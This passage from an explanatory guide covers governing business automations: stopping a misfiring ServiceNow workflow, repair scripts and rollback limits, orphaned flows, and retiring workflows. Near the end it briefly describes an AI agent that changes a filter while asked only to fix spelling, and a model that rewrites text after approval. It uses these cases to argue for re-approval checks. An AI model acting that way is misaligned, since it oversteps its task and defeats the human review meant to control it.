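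AI tools for troubleshooting probably wouldn't help much here. ServiceNow's *Flows, subflows, and actions release notes* announced a troubleshooting agent in September 2026, but in this case every step worked as designed. The agent would need to be told that the company didn't want closed incidents moved.

### Stopping it

The administrator should first deactivate the workflow, so that it doesn't start again when the clerk deactivates an eleventh account. Runs already in progress may need cancelling separately. An answer in *how to terminate a running flow in a waiting state* (2024), another ServiceNow forum discussion, explains how to cancel one run, or several at once, from a list.

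Cancelling a run doesn't reverse what it has done. Amazon Web Services warns that when a user cancels a run in AppFlow, its data-transfer service, any data already written stays at the destination. With some types of transfer, the run still finishes its whole batch after the user cancels it.

An administrator who can't quickly find the switch that turns off an automation can use the cruder method of disabling the identity it runs as. This works best when the automation has its own service account, because disabling a shared account also stops everything else that uses it.

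### Which changes can the company undo?

ServiceNow's rollback feature is mainly for upgrades and deletions. ServiceNow's *Roll back and delete recovery* lists the events that create a rollback record: deletions by a script, patch upgrades, the activation of certain plugins, and scripts that an administrator runs by hand with the "Record for Rollback?" box ticked. Ordinary updates by a workflow or business rule are not on the list. ServiceNow's *Rollback context properties* mentions a rollback record for workflows, but that record is for comparing their runs before and after an upgrade.

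The company will therefore probably have to write a repair script. The script should restore each old assignee from the log, but only where the incident is still assigned to the manager the workflow put there, so that it doesn't overwrite corrections people have made since. It should also suppress notifications, because restoring 5,000 incidents could send 5,000 more emails. An administrator can try it on ten incidents first and should tick the rollback box, which makes the repair reversible for a few days.

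That box doesn't guarantee that a rollback will work. In *Rolling back background script*, Roopa (2024) reported stopping a script that had got stuck in a loop and begun updating every change request, then finding that the rollback option didn't work. This is one user's account, and the cause is unclear, but it is a good reason to keep a separate copy of the old values.

| Effect of the mistake | Can the company undo it? |
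|---|---|
| Managers' names on 5,000 closed incidents | Yes, if a log or the incidents' history still holds the old names |
| A manager's access to a confidential complaint | It can remove the access, but the manager may already have read the complaint |
| Notification emails | No, it can only send a correction |
| Monthly figures that credit managers with old tickets | It can recalculate them, but people may already have acted on them |
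| Copies of the incidents in another system | Only by correcting that system as well |

If the log shows that somebody opened the complaint, the company may have a data protection problem as well as a technical one. The repair script should not alter or delete that evidence.

### When the owner leaves

Microsoft's *Manage orphaned flows when the owner leaves the organization* defines an orphaned workflow as one that no longer has a valid owner. The platform slows these workflows, notifies all their owners, and turns them off after 14 days if nobody acts. If the departed employee was the only owner, the notice may not reach anyone.

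Microsoft supplies a script that searches for orphaned workflows, but it checks only whether an owner's account exists in the company directory. Many companies disable a former employee's account long before deleting it, and in the meantime the script would treat that person's workflows as having a valid owner.

There appears to be no published measurement of how many automations have no owner. The nearest figures come from companies that sell management or security tools. ScriptRunner's *The State of Microsoft Automation 2026* surveyed 180 IT staff at large companies, which together ran more than 45,000 scripts and workflows. Only 28% of respondents said their organisation fully enforced its governance policies, and 14% said it had no such policies. A survey of 200 security chiefs by the company Nokod, reported in Claw Times, found that security teams could track just 44% of the agents,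 apps and automations that business users had built. Neither survey measures ownership, and an automation that the security team can't see may still have a conscientious owner. Microsoft offers a dashboard that lists apps and workflows without an owner, so companies can count their own.

Before an employee's last day, their manager should receive a list of the employee's automations and either name a new owner for each or retire it. The new owner then has to replace the connections and test the automation. The account deactivation that starts the inactive-user workflow could also trigger a check for automations the handover missed.

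### When something changes after approval

A workflow can go wrong without anyone editing it. If the company starts storing harassment complaints in the Incident table, the inactive-user workflow will move them to managers, with no error and no new version to review. Whoever changes a shared table needs a list of the automations that use it, and the owners of those automations should rerun their tests. Microsoft suggests using the inventory to find every workflow that depends on a connector due for withdrawal. A new version of a model can also change the behavior of any workflow that calls it.

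When an AI edits an approved automation, the old approval shouldn't carry over. An agent asked to fix a spelling mistake in an email may also "simplify" the filter. It is safest to keep the approved version running while the edited one waits as a draft. ServiceNow's *Workflow Studio release notes* describe a feature that compares two versions and shows what was added, removed or updated, so the reviewer only has to read the changes. A spelling correction can then go through quickly, while a new filter or run-as identity goes back to a specialist.

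The company should keep its own copy of the approved version, because ServiceNow stores at most 200 history entries per workflow and then overwrites old ones. An agent that edits in many small steps could reach that limit. A copied workflow also loses its assigned roles and runs as the system user or with the initiating user's roles, so it needs its own approval even if its steps are identical.

*Guarded Commits* (2026) proposes enforcing this just before an irreversible action. The system checks that the item about to take effect is the one the person approved, and that any reused approval is still valid. In the publishing example, this would catch a model that rewrote the text after the reviewer clicked "approve". The design makes sense, but the paper does not compare its performance in deployment.

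Where a platform can't enforce such a rule, a scheduled script can detect violations. Microsoft records when somebody last modified a workflow and whose account they used, so the script could compare that time with the approval date and suspend any workflow edited since. The account name may not show whether the person or their AI agent made the edit, but the workflow needs a new approval in either case.

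### Retiring an automation

Rencore's *Power Platform sprawl* recommends archiving experimental apps and workflows after 90 days without activity and deleting them after 180. Rencore sells software for this, but the advice is sound for true experiments. It would be a bad rule for all automations, because some, such as a year-end accounting workflow, are still needed even though they are inactive for most of the year.

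Before deleting a workflow, the owner should switch it off for at least one full business cycle and see whether anyone complains. Microsoft's *Restore accidentally deleted flows* (2026) describes a 21-day window for owners to recover a deleted workflow, which is too short if nobody will notice the loss for months.

Deleting the workflow may leave its access in place, so somebody also has to revoke its tokens and remove any service account that nothing else uses. The approval record and change log should be kept after the workflow is deleted, because the log may be the only explanation if an auditor asks next year why a manager's name is on a ticket from 2021.
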